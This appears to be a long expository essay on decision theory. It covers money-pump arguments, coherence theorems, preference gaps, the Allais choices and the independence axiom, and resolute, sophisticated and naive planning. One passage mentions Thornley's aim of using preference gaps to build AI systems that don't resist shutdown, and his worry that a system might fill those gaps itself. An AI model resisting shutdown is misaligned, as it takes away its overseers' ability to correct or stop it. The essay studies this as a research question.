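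A more modest way to resist the trivial utility functions is to ask what else they predict. An agent that values each swap at 2 units should also pay 1 unit to exchange contract A for an identical copy of contract A. The professor presumably wouldn't. If we reply that only swaps between different contracts count, and add another exception each time he surprises us, the function doesn't predict any of his choices. Arbital cites Steve Omohundro's example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who wastes a lot of money on taxis. If she just likes taxi rides, she should sometimes take one that ends where it began. That makes the excuse testable, though it doesn't prove that she is irrational if she really does have such tastes.

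The agent's preferences also have to concern what it ends up with. A commenter under *A confusion about preference orderings* argued that ending with a worse final outcome shows that something was wrong with the agent's preferences, but ending in a state it will later pay to leave does not. The commenter granted that the pump therefore depends on substantive assumptions about which outcomes are final.

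### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) build that restriction into the mathematics of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step, the agent's current state and action determine its next state. A policy specifies an action for every state at every time. Only the state at time T has any value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so that case is trivial.

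The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where every state has the same value. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If that policy is optimal, state A must be at least as valuable as state B, because the agent stays in A when it could go to B. It also stays in B when it could go to A, so A and B must be equally valuable. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so all the values must be equal.

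The general proof works back from the last step. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it, at any state and time, would lead to a better final state. Each possible departure therefore gives an inequality v(X) ≥ v(Y), where v is the value of ending in a state, X is where the policy leads, and Y is where the agent would end up if it departed once and then followed the policy again. If these inequalities form a loop, all the states in the loop must have equal value. If loops connect all the final states, they must all have equal value. Otherwise, we can group the states that must be equal, order the groups to respect the remaining inequalities, and give each group a different value in that order.

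Wentworth and Lorell say the policies that fail are those with inconsistent revealed preferences connecting all the final states. Early in their proof, they define an inconsistency as a reversal, where the agent goes to A from one state and to B from another, though it could have gone to either from both states. This definition is slightly too narrow because it leaves out cycles. Suppose an agent takes A over B, B over C and C over A, each from a different state that offers only those two options. It never reverses itself, yet its policy is consistent only with equal values for A, B and C. The theorem holds if such cycles also count as inconsistencies, which Wentworth and Lorell assume at the end of the proof.

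Now suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and moving into C is irreversible. From A or B, the agent can stay or move to either of the other states. With one decision left, the policy of always staying gives v(A) = v(B), because the agent stays in each when it could move to the other. It also gives v(A) ≥ v(C). It doesn't require v(C) ≥ v(A) or v(C) ≥ v(B), because an agent in C has no choice to make. The values v(A) = v(B) = 1 and v(C) = 0 therefore fit the policy, and the agent looks like one that sensibly avoids C. The same policy was incoherent when the agent could leave C.

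Even with an irreversible step, some policies require all the values to be equal. Suppose there are two decisions, and the agent's policy is to go to C at the first and to stay wherever it is at the second. The first decision requires v(C) ≥ v(A), since the agent would have ended in A if it had stayed there. The second requires v(A) ≥ v(C), since an agent still in A would refuse to move to C. It also requires v(A) = v(B), as before, so all three values must be equal. For example, someone with this policy would retire for good this year but would refuse to retire next year if still working.

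This result doesn't require the agent to undo any trade. But an agent that starts in A goes to C and stays there, so anyone watching would conclude that it likes C best. The inconsistency lies in what it would have done at a decision it never reaches. It also disappears if we distinguish reaching C early from reaching it late. The policy is optimal if early C has a value of 2, A and B have a value of 1, and late C has a value of 0.

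### What the restriction to final states does

Wentworth and Lorell call the restriction "load-bearing". If we can also put rewards on earlier steps, we can reward whatever the policy does by enough to outweigh everything later, so every policy is optimal for some set of rewards. They compare this to electric fields, where some arrangement of charges will produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum away from the charges. Likewise, coherence constrains behaviour only at a distance from the things the agent cares about. A later reviewer of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* made a similar point, that what counts as an agent defeating its own goals depends on what those goals are about and on its environment.

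Wentworth and Lorell also think the theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that coherence isn't really about trades or exploiters, since it mentions neither. A commenter replied that the theorem can omit them only because it starts with values over outcomes, whereas the usual task is to derive values from preferences. The commenter also asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to be one of the agents the theorem constrains. Wentworth answered that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over distant things. The commenter still saw a large gap between having some preferences about the distant future and being an all-out maximiser of it. The theorem doesn't close this gap, and because it involves no chance, it has no bearing on the independence axiom. Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof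 fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

Describing states raises the same problem as describing outcomes. Another commenter imagined a building with a front door, a side door and two prize rooms. An agent that goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door is inconsistent, unless it values the rooms equally. But if the state records which door the agent used, "room A from the front" and "room A from the side" are different states. The agent may value having gone straight ahead, in which case its policy is optimal. If every state contains its own history, no two paths lead to the same state, so the theorem has no cases to apply to.

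Steve Byrnes noted a related exception. If the agent always starts in the same place and only one path leads to each state, then any path it takes is the best way to get to where it ends up. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. Byrnes thought the real world is not like that in practice, because as far as anyone can measure, different routes do lead to the same endpoint. The laws of physics preserve information, so a wish never to use one's little finger is, in principle, equivalent to some absurdly complicated wish about the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050, but he considered this an irrelevant technicality. An agent that cares only about what a history ledger will show in 2050 can do as it likes for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody could ever tamper with the ledger, Byrnes thought, we should say that the agent's preferences are really about the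 whole course of events, and that the ledger is just a way of implementing them.

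## Can an agent with gaps in its preferences protect itself by refusing to go back?

An agent can remember which options it has turned down without caring about that history, and consult the record only when it has no preference between its current options. Elliott Thornley argues that this is enough to protect an agent that violates completeness, meaning that it cannot compare some of its options.

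### A gap is not a tie

Suppose somebody offers you your long-lost wedding album for your Fabergé egg, and you have no preference between them. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a gap in your preferences, which means you find neither the egg at least as good as the album nor the album at least as good as the egg. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses this example to show that having to choose doesn't make anyone's preferences complete, because you can pick arbitrarily between the egg and the album, and pick arbitrarily again when the egg comes with a dollar.

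No utility function can represent this kind of gap. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the album would have the same utility as the egg and the same utility as the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but you prefer it with the dollar.

Many people see nothing wrong with such gaps. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that gaps are very common in everyday life and that orthodox theory gives no advice to people who have them.

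In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends completeness but denies that it requires an opinion about every possible pair of options. An agent needs only a method for ranking two options when it compares them, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. His definition of a gap also includes insensitivity to some small changes, because otherwise gaps would make no practical difference. Relabelling all of a consistent agent's ties as gaps, for example, wouldn't make it any easier to exploit.

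### The pump for completeness

Let A be the egg with $10, B the album with $10, and A− the egg with $9. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It holds A and knows that it can swap A for B, and then B for A−. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with the same egg and a dollar less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

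If the agent tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends up with A− a quarter of the time. An exploiter can do much better by repeating refused offers. On average, the agent then gives up the egg after two offers and buys it back after two more. The exploiter can then start over, and the agent loses its $10 after 40 offers on average.

But nothing forces the agent to lose, because it could keep the album without going against its preferences. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing pump and admits that it's a poor way to make money, since the exploiter may end up with an egg instead of an album. He still thinks that the agent makes a mistake if it swaps A for B, because it gives up something it prefers to A−. That isn't true of the later swap of the album for A−. He therefore defends a principle of precaution: if an agent can have X now, it should not leave itself a later choice between a worse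 version of X and something it doesn't prefer to that version.

An agent that takes this precaution avoids Chang's pump, but Gustafsson has another pump designed to exploit it. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The exploiter will offer A−, A−− (the egg with $8), B and B− (the album with $9), in that order.

If the agent reaches the offer of B−, it might take either B− or A, because it has no preference between them. Refusing B could therefore leave it with B− and could not get it anything it prefers to B, so it would take B as a precaution. When it is offered A−−, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and again it might take either. Refusing A− at the start could therefore leave it with A−− and could not get it anything it prefers to A−. So it takes A− and pays a dollar to keep its own egg.

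### Refusing the worse egg

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent swaps A for B and is then offered A−, which it likes less than A. Because it has turned down A, it refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A−.

The policy also protects the agent against Gustafsson's four offers. An agent that has turned down B won't take B−, and one that has turned down A− won't take A−−. Refusing A− at the start can therefore lead only to A or B. The agent prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer A− to B, so it has no reason to accept A− at the start.

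Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it reasons backwards from them. Suppose turning down A leads to a choice between X and Y. The agent would turn down A only if at least one of X and Y is no worse than A. If X is worse than A, the policy requires Y. The agent doesn't prefer X to Y in this case, because then Y would also be worse than A and the agent wouldn't have turned A down.

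The policy protects the agent only if it knows which trades it will face. Suppose it gives up A expecting to keep B, and then learns that it must exchange B for either A− or A−−. The policy rules out both. Thornley would blame this loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

The agent can still go back in some ways. It may swap the album for A itself, or for the egg with $11, but not for a worse egg. This rules out the trade an exploiter needs, which would return the agent to its starting point minus a fee.

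An agent that refuses to go back has to remember options it has turned down. An agent that holds the album with $10 may accept the egg with $9 if it has always held the album, but not if it once turned down the egg with $10. It doesn't have to remember every option, though. If it has turned down the egg with $10 and the egg with $8, it can forget the egg with $8, since anything worse than the egg with $8 is also worse than the egg with $10.

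Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalized this idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent picks any plan it still finds acceptable that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In Chang's pump, the agent starts with three possible results, A, B and A−, and rejects A− because A is better. If it then swaps A for B, both B and A− look acceptable when it considers them afresh, but it keeps B because A− was worse than A at the start.

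Petersen separates pumps that force a loss from pumps that merely allow one. When the offers are certain, even a short-sighted agent with gaps can avoid forced losses, as long as its preferences contain no circle with a strict preference in it. Gustafsson's four offers are consistent with this, because they work only against an agent that looks ahead, takes precautions and might accept B− at the end. To avoid losses that its preferences merely allow, the agent needs the new rule. If it follows the rule and chooses its plan again at each step, it never ends up with anything it would have rejected at the start. This also holds when chance is involved, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen doesn't need this condition if the agent uses sophisticated choice.

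A rule that settles the choices an agent's preferences leave open might seem to fill the gaps in those preferences, because after giving up A, the agent reliably keeps B when it could have A−, just as if it preferred B. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could equally have set off for the water. A commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that, on this account, the agent fills all its gaps at the first step.

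Both descriptions fit a single run of choices. But if we could restart the agent many times, it might sometimes keep the egg and sometimes take the album, and still do both after we added a dollar to the egg. An expected utility maximiser that values the dollar could not do that. Petersen also considers agents that come across options they had never thought of, and proves that some gaps always remain, no matter how many choices these agents face.

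### Should it matter what the agent passed up?

Gustafsson rejects such policies because they violate separability, his principle that only the options an agent can still reach matter to its choice. When the agent chooses between the album and A−, it is therefore irrelevant that it passed up A earlier. An earlier plan doesn't change this. In the pump with four offers, the agent presumably planned to avoid B− only because it could get B, and it can no longer get B when it is offered B−. So he sees nothing irrational in taking B−.

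Thornley responds, in the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, that his policy uses the past only as a tiebreaker. An agent with gaps in its preferences never has to refuse a swap it wants, whereas an agent with circular preferences that sticks to a plan must do so at some point.

If Gustafsson is right, the agent is permitted to take A−, but it doesn't follow that it will. Thornley wants to know whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and for that it is enough that an agent with gaps can protect itself without acting against its own preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Thornley and Petersen to argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

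Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, but even so it has an odd consequence. Suppose the agent is certain that it will keep the album once it has it. Gustafsson still considers it irrational to swap A for B, because he thinks the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Yet the agent correctly expects to end up with the album, which it likes no less than the egg, so it's hard to see what it has done wrong.

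### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's 2019 post *Why Subagents?* had already proposed a defence that needs no memory. It models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximisers, each of whom can veto any trade. The committee accepts only trades that all its members want, so no series of trades can leave it with a worse version of what it started with. Such an agent would never swap the egg for the album.

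Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that this agent is too cautious. They imagine themselves, John and David, as a committee choosing a pizza:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. If nobody offers them pepperoni directly for mushroom, they are stuck with mushroom. They could avoid this by signing a contract beforehand in which they give up these two vetoes. The contract fills the gaps, because the committee now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

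Whether John and David both gain from the contract depends on which offers they expect. Suppose the committee holds mushroom and can certainly swap it for anchovy. With probability q, it can then swap anchovy for pepperoni. Under the contract, John's expected utility is 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and David's is 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q. Without the contract, John gets 2 and David gets 1.

| Chance of a further offer (q) | John with the contract (2 without) | David with the contract (1 without) |
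|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

John gains only if a further offer is more likely than not. He decides by his own estimate of that probability, q, so if he puts it at 0.4, he won't sign even if David is sure the offer will come. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes shared beliefs.

They deal with unequal chances by randomising the contract, so that the committee ends up with anchovy as often as before but some of its chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni. Suppose q is 0.25, and John and David sign before they know whether they will start with mushroom or anchovy, which are equally likely. David gives up his veto for certain, and John gives up his with probability 1/3. They still end up with anchovy half the time, but with mushroom a third of the time and pepperoni a sixth. Each gains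 1/6 of a unit on average. For any q up to one half, such a contract moves a probability of q/(2(1 − q)) from mushroom to pepperoni, and this amount approaches zero as q does.

Randomising doesn't help when the committee is certain to start with mushroom and q is one half or less. Without the contract, the committee would never have ended up with anchovy, so anything John gives up makes anchovy more likely. This case is an exception to Wentworth and Lorell's claim that filling such gaps always brings a strict improvement.

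A commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* thought the argument works only if trades are reversible and the agent has several chances to make them. Another replied that irreversibility matters only because it gives the return trade a probability of zero. The row where q is 0 in the example shows this case.

Thornley replied that the committee misses out on pepperoni only because its members judge each swap by itself. He extended his policy to cover future offers, so that the agent rules out any series of trades if another available series has a result at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If the agent knows that pepperoni will follow, it accepts the anchovy without needing a contract. If it can't see that far ahead, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

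Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley's agent would then treat the swap for anchovy as a lottery. When q is 0.25, David prefers this lottery to mushroom and John prefers mushroom, so the agent has a preference gap between the two and may accept or refuse the swap.

Another commenter objected that keeping the original item is still a mistake in such cases, since the lottery might turn out better and would never turn out worse. Thornley showed that this standard leads to a circular ranking. B beats a coin toss between B− and A+ (a slightly better A), because B is better than B− and no worse than A+. That coin toss beats A, because A+ is better than A and B− is no worse than A. Likewise, A beats a coin toss between A− and B+, and that coin toss beats B.

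Thornley conceded that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no evident reason to keep them. If it came to prefer the egg to the album, it would choose the egg, and it has no objection to that now. This is a problem for him because he hopes to use such gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and a system might fill them in itself.

### When there is only one offer

If the committee holds mushroom and knows that its only offer will be anchovy, the gain from a contract disappears, because John would lose 1 unit and get nothing in return. But the members can still gain from a contract about a single offer if they sign it before they know what the offer will be.

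Lederman describes a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no fixed rate for trading one for the other. She has a preference gap between keeping what she holds and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping what she holds and trading two apples for four oranges. We can treat her as a committee with one member who counts apples and another who counts oranges. Suppose she will get exactly one of these offers, with equal probability. If the members commit in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, each expects to gain (4 − 2)/2 = 1 fruit of the kind they count, so both would agree to this even though no second offer will follow.

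It's less clear that the consumer herself gains. Whichever offer comes, she ends up with something she doesn't prefer to what she had. Lederman proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. By this axiom, she shouldn't prefer the contract to keeping what she has. But Lederman also proves that, given some other plausible assumptions, an agent with gaps like hers can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence.

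## Why does the case for the independence axiom need a trade before the draw and another after it?

An agent can have complete preferences over lotteries, with no cycles, and still violate independence. Armstrong's result on strong pumps implies that nobody can exploit such an agent through trades that all happen before the draw, because those trades would require cyclic preferences. The same is true of trades that all happen after the draw. The exploiter has to trade with the agent both before and after the draw, using a conflict between what it wants before the draw and what it wants afterwards.

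### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation of the independence axiom in 1953. Suppose somebody will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. You choose between S1 and R1, and separately between S2 and R2.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| R1 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
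| S2 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| R2 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

S1 gives a million for certain. R1 gives an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. S2 gives an 11% chance of a million, and R2 gives a 10% chance of five million. Many people prefer S1 to R1 but R2 to S2.

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. If the ticket is one of the first eleven (a low ticket), both pairs leave you with the same choice between S, a sure million, and R, ten chances in eleven of five million and otherwise nothing. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers S to R to choose S1 and S2, and anyone who prefers R to S to choose R1 and R2. Anyone who satisfies all four axioms and is indifferent between S and R must also be indifferent between the options in each pair.

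A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* suggested testing whether these choices come from regret, which need not violate independence, by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser what happened. One person replied that they would still choose S1 and R2. But in a later reply, about a friend who would get $10 or $50 instead of millions, the writer picked the risky option both times.

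### A contract before the draw and a swap after it

Armstrong's proof in *Money pumping* starts by restating the axiom. If an agent prefers the lottery pA + (1−p)C to the lottery pB + (1−p)D, it must prefer A to B or C to D. That is, for at least one result of the draw, it must prefer what the first lottery gives to what the second gives.

Suppose an agent violates this. It prefers the first lottery, yet it likes B at least as much as A and D at least as much as C. It holds the second lottery. Before the draw, the exploiter offers, for a fee, a binding contract to replace B with A, or D with C, whichever the agent draws. The agent pays, because the contract gives it the lottery it prefers. After the draw, it holds A or C, and the exploiter offers to swap A back for B, or C back for D. The agent does not object to either swap. It ends up with what it would have drawn without the trades, minus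 the fee.

If the agent satisfies the axiom, any swap it strictly wants before the draw will, for at least one result, give it something strictly better than what it would have had without the swap. After that result, no series of trades it would accept leads back to the worse option, so no pump of this kind is certain to work.

With the Allais choices, the exploiter needs a second trade only if the ticket is low, because the contract changes nothing on the other tickets. The exploiter makes this trade after somebody announces that the ticket is low but before they announce which one it is. Whichever of S and R the agent then prefers, the exploiter can use one of the two pairs to pump money from the agent. Suppose each swap costs $1,000.

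| | Agent that prefers S to R | Agent that prefers R to S |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | S2 | R1 |
| Pays $1,000 before the draw for | R2 | S1 |
| After a low ticket, pays another $1,000 for | S | R |
| Result after a low ticket | S, minus $2,000 | R, minus $2,000 |
| Result after any other ticket | Minus $1,000 | $1 million, minus $1,000 |

The agent loses money whichever ticket is drawn, and the exploiter collects $1,110 on average. If the agent is indifferent between S and R, either pump works as long as the exploiter charges nothing for the second swap.

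The exploiter can't repeat the trades, because an agent that has just paid to swap S for R won't pay to swap back, and nobody can undo the announcement that the ticket is low.

In a comment on *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Tommccabe described a scheme in which someone trades the same two gambles back and forth repeatedly. That would be a strong pump, which requires circular preferences, and the Allais choices aren't circular. Tommccabe cited experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, but they studied a different inconsistency, in which people choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Another commenter correctly described the pump for the Allais choices, in which the person pays one penny before the news about the ticket and another after it.

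### Hammond's result

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from two conditions on how an agent makes a series of choices. *On The Independence Axiom* calls them dynamic consistency and consequentialism. A dynamically consistent agent carries out the plans it makes. A consequentialist agent, in a sense unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, bases each choice only on what is still possible. Gustafsson calls this principle separability.

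The argument for independence starts with an agent that prefers X to Y. With probability p it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will get Z. If it gets to choose, Z is no longer possible, so by consequentialism it takes X. Dynamic consistency then requires that it already planned to take X. Planning to take X means choosing pX + (1−p)Z over pY + (1−p)Z, so the agent can't prefer the second lottery. Ruling out indifference as well requires a stricter form of dynamic consistency, in which the agent would carry out any plan it considers best or tied for best. The argument also assumes that the agent values a plan only for the lottery it produces.

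The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) puts the result the other way round: anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will, over time, be either inconsistent or non-consequentialist. A defender of another theory can try to show that it escapes the argument, or accept that its followers will be inconsistent or non-consequentialist and argue that this is not a flaw.

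### Three ways to plan

An agent that makes the Allais choices can plan in three ways. One such agent follows risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends. The rule weights each gain by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. For this example, the function is the square of the probability. The utility of money rises evenly from 0 for nothing to 1 for a million dollars, and five million has a utility of 1.4.

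S1 then scores 1 and R1 scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.4, or about 0.984, so the agent prefers S1. S2 scores 0.0121 and R2 scores 0.014, so the agent prefers R2, which completes the Allais pair of choices. After a low ticket, S scores 1 and R scores (10/11)² × 1.4, or about 1.157, so the agent prefers R.

This agent holds R1, and the exploiter announces in advance both trades from the right-hand column of the last table. If the agent uses naive choice, it picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. That plan is to buy S1 and keep it. But if the ticket is low, the agent changes its mind and pays again for R. It therefore loses $1,000 or $2,000.

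A sophisticated agent predicts that it would buy R after a low ticket. Buying S1 would therefore leave it with R1 minus the fees, so it refuses and keeps R1. A resolute agent buys S1 and keeps S after a low ticket, even though R then has a higher score. It pays $1,000 in total and gets the lottery it wanted.

Armstrong conceded at the end of his proof that an agent can violate independence, foresee the pump and behave as if it obeyed the axiom. But *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump that exploits agents because they look ahead. The agent starts with S1, the sure million. The exploiter first asks for $1,000 to go away. If the agent refuses and the ticket is low, the exploiter will offer it R in exchange for S at no charge.

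The sophisticated agent knows it would accept R after the draw, so refusing to pay would turn its sure million into R1. R1 scores 0.984 and a million minus $1,000 scores 0.999, so the agent pays $1,000 to keep the million it already had. This is its only trade, and it makes it before the draw to avoid the trade it would otherwise make afterwards.

| | Pump that starts with R1 | Pump that starts with S1 |
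|---|---|---|
| Naive | Loses $1,000 or $2,000 | Pays nothing but ends up with R1 |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing and keeps R1 | Pays $1,000 to keep S1 |
| Resolute | Pays $1,000 for S1 and keeps it | Pays nothing and keeps S1 |

*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out in the comments that this is false on the usual definition of a money pump. The author agreed and added a note saying that only resolute agents are immune.

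The pumps so far depend on which of S and R the agent prefers. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, avoided this dependence by adding a coin toss. On heads the agent holds S2, and on tails it holds R1. After the toss, but before the ticket is drawn, it can pay a small fee to swap S2 for R2 or R1 for S1. If it makes the Allais choices, it pays for the swap whichever way the coin lands.

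Without the swaps, the whole arrangement gives the agent a 5% chance of five million, a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of nothing. The swaps leave these chances unchanged, but the agent pays a fee. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds an opening offer, in which the exploiter asks for a smaller fee to leave the agent alone. An agent that looks ahead accepts this offer. The argument assumes that the agent prefers better prizes when the probabilities are the same, which Buchak accepts.

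These pumps work only on agents whose preferences reverse. The axiom also rules out preferring X to Y but becoming indifferent when the same Z is mixed into both. For example, someone who judges every lottery by its worst outcome prefers a million to nothing, but is indifferent between nothing and a coin toss for the million. Their preferences never reverse, so Armstrong's contract doesn't work on them. Gustafsson covers such cases by adding the premise that improving one of the prizes always improves the lottery. That premise is very plausible, but someone who looks only at the worst outcome rejects it, and the pump gives them no reason to accept it.

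### Is it rational to stick to the plan?

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). *On The Independence Axiom* compares resolute choice to keeping any commitment that was worth making but has since become a burden.

A commenter under the post objected that a resolute agent passes up a free gain. In the pump that starts with S1, the agent keeps S after the draw, which scores 1, when it could have R, which scores 1.157, at no charge. The commenter found it odd to condemn money pumps for leaving people predictably worse off and then excuse this choice. The resolute agent can answer that, judged before the draw, its plan scores 1 and the sophisticated agent's scores 0.999. Both comparisons are correct, but one is made after the draw and the other before it.

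Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what a resolute agent is doing and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments:

- It acts against its preference. After a low ticket it prefers R but keeps S. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because its preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. The plan was a good way to get what it wanted earlier, but no longer is.
- It changes its preference when it adopts the plan, and now prefers S. If it had to give up its original preferences to avoid the pump, Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument against them.
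- It makes itself unable to accept R, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But that is an extra option which the exploiter's offers didn't include. If we add it, we can also attach a cost that makes it unattractive.
- It has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs its preference for R. Gustafsson replies that this should already be part of its overall preferences.
- It counts "S, having stuck to the plan" as a different outcome from S. Its preferences may then be consistent, but he thinks it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake.
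- It follows the plan unless it prefers not to. This can help an agent with gaps in its preferences, but not one that prefers R.

Thornley put the first two accounts to the post's author as a dilemma. Either the agent acts against its preferences or it has new ones, and neither is a defence of the preferences it started with. The author replied that a resolute agent's preferences concern the whole course of events and never change. The agent seems to prefer R after a low ticket only if we assume that its preferences at that point can't depend on the other tickets.

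The author's main example was an agent that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth. Another commenter didn't think this example made the case, because an agent that obeys independence also sticks to its plans. The author needed a situation in which such an agent kept to its plan even though it would have chosen differently if it had reconsidered.

In a 2022 comment quoted in the post, the researcher Scott Garrabrant gave a reason why the other tickets might still matter. He called expected utility maximisation "a mistake", because every argument for it that he knew of assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you would have observed something else. An updateless agent continues to care about those worlds. It chooses a single policy that covers every possible observation and judges each action as part of that policy.

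An updateless agent that draws a low ticket in the first pair still counts the 89 tickets that would have paid it a million, so it keeps S. In the second pair those tickets would have paid nothing, so it takes R. None of the pumps works on it. A commenter under *Money pumping* had noticed this gap in Armstrong's proof, which assumes that the agent compares A with B the same way before and after the draw. The commenter argued that an agent that violates independence must let its preferences change as events occur or be inconsistent over time.

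*Why you must maximize expected utility* relies on the step that Garrabrant rejects. It argues that if one result of an experiment would make an option more attractive to you, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. An updateless agent can reply that R is more attractive after a low ticket only to someone who has stopped caring about the other tickets.

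But updateless choice doesn't require violating independence. An expected utility maximiser can also choose a complete policy in advance. If its utilities and probabilities are fixed, it would make the same choices if it reconsidered after each observation. A commenter who described the origins of updateless decision theory said that its first write-up still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder. So Garrabrant's point weakens one argument for the axiom but doesn't show that the axiom is wrong.

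Mark Machina gave an example in which something that didn't happen seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother then prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she could still give it to Benjamin. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. Once we describe the outcomes properly, her choice depends only on what she can still bring about.

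That seems right about the mother. But if the Allais chooser describes outcomes the same way, "a million, when most other tickets would also have paid a million" can be a separate outcome too. Gustafsson would then have to say that it is reasonable to care about fairness but unreasonable to care about the tickets nobody drew. He holds that rationality limits what we may care about, but the pump can't support that limit, because an agent that cares about the other tickets doesn't lose any money.

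### If nobody makes the second offer

SilasBarta argued under *Expected utility without the independence axiom* that a preference is not a standing promise to trade, and that point matters here too. He added that the people who made the Allais choices in experiments had no chance to make the trades in the pump. Tommccabe replied that it is hard to see what "prefer" means if you wouldn't make the trade when somebody offered it.

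Armstrong's pump requires the agent to make each trade only once, when it wants to, which is a weaker requirement than a standing promise. But the exploiter has to come back after the draw. Suppose the agent pays $1,000 to swap R1 for S1, and the exploiter then leaves. The agent has $1 million minus $1,000, which it prefers to R1, and an observer would say it had bought insurance. If the ticket is low, the agent may wish it had R, but it hasn't paid to return to where it started.

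Armstrong acknowledged this ambiguity in the comments under *Money pumping*. If uncertainty makes you nervous, someone who charges you to remove it is either money-pumping you or selling you a service. He remarked that most people see the transaction as a service when they pay and as a money pump afterwards.

In the pump that starts with S1, the agent pays before the draw only because it expects the second offer. Suppose the exploiter will offer R with probability q after a low ticket. If the agent refuses to pay now, it has a 0.1q chance of getting five million and a 0.01q chance of getting nothing, and otherwise it keeps its million. Under the agent's own rule, the score for refusing is (1 − 0.01q)² + 0.4 × (0.1q)², which equals 1 − 0.02q + 0.0041q². To keep its million, a sophisticated agent would pay at most the difference between this score and 1, converted into dollars.

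| Chance of the second offer (q) | Most the agent would pay beforehand |
|---|---|
| 1 | $15,900 |
| 0.5 | $8,975 |
| 0.1 | $1,959 |
| 0 | Nothing |

The first row is enough for Gustafsson's argument, which needs only one possible situation. Someone deciding whether to change their preferences might care more about which row they are in. An agent that is rightly sure nobody will make the second offer can prefer S1 to R1 and R2 to S2 without paying anything to keep its million.

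## Do many gambles make an agent maximise an average without the independence axiom?

Even an agent that never meets an exploiter takes many gambles in its lifetime. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong argued that an agent that faces enough independent gambles and receives the sum of their results must choose almost as if only their averages mattered, even if it rejects the independence axiom.

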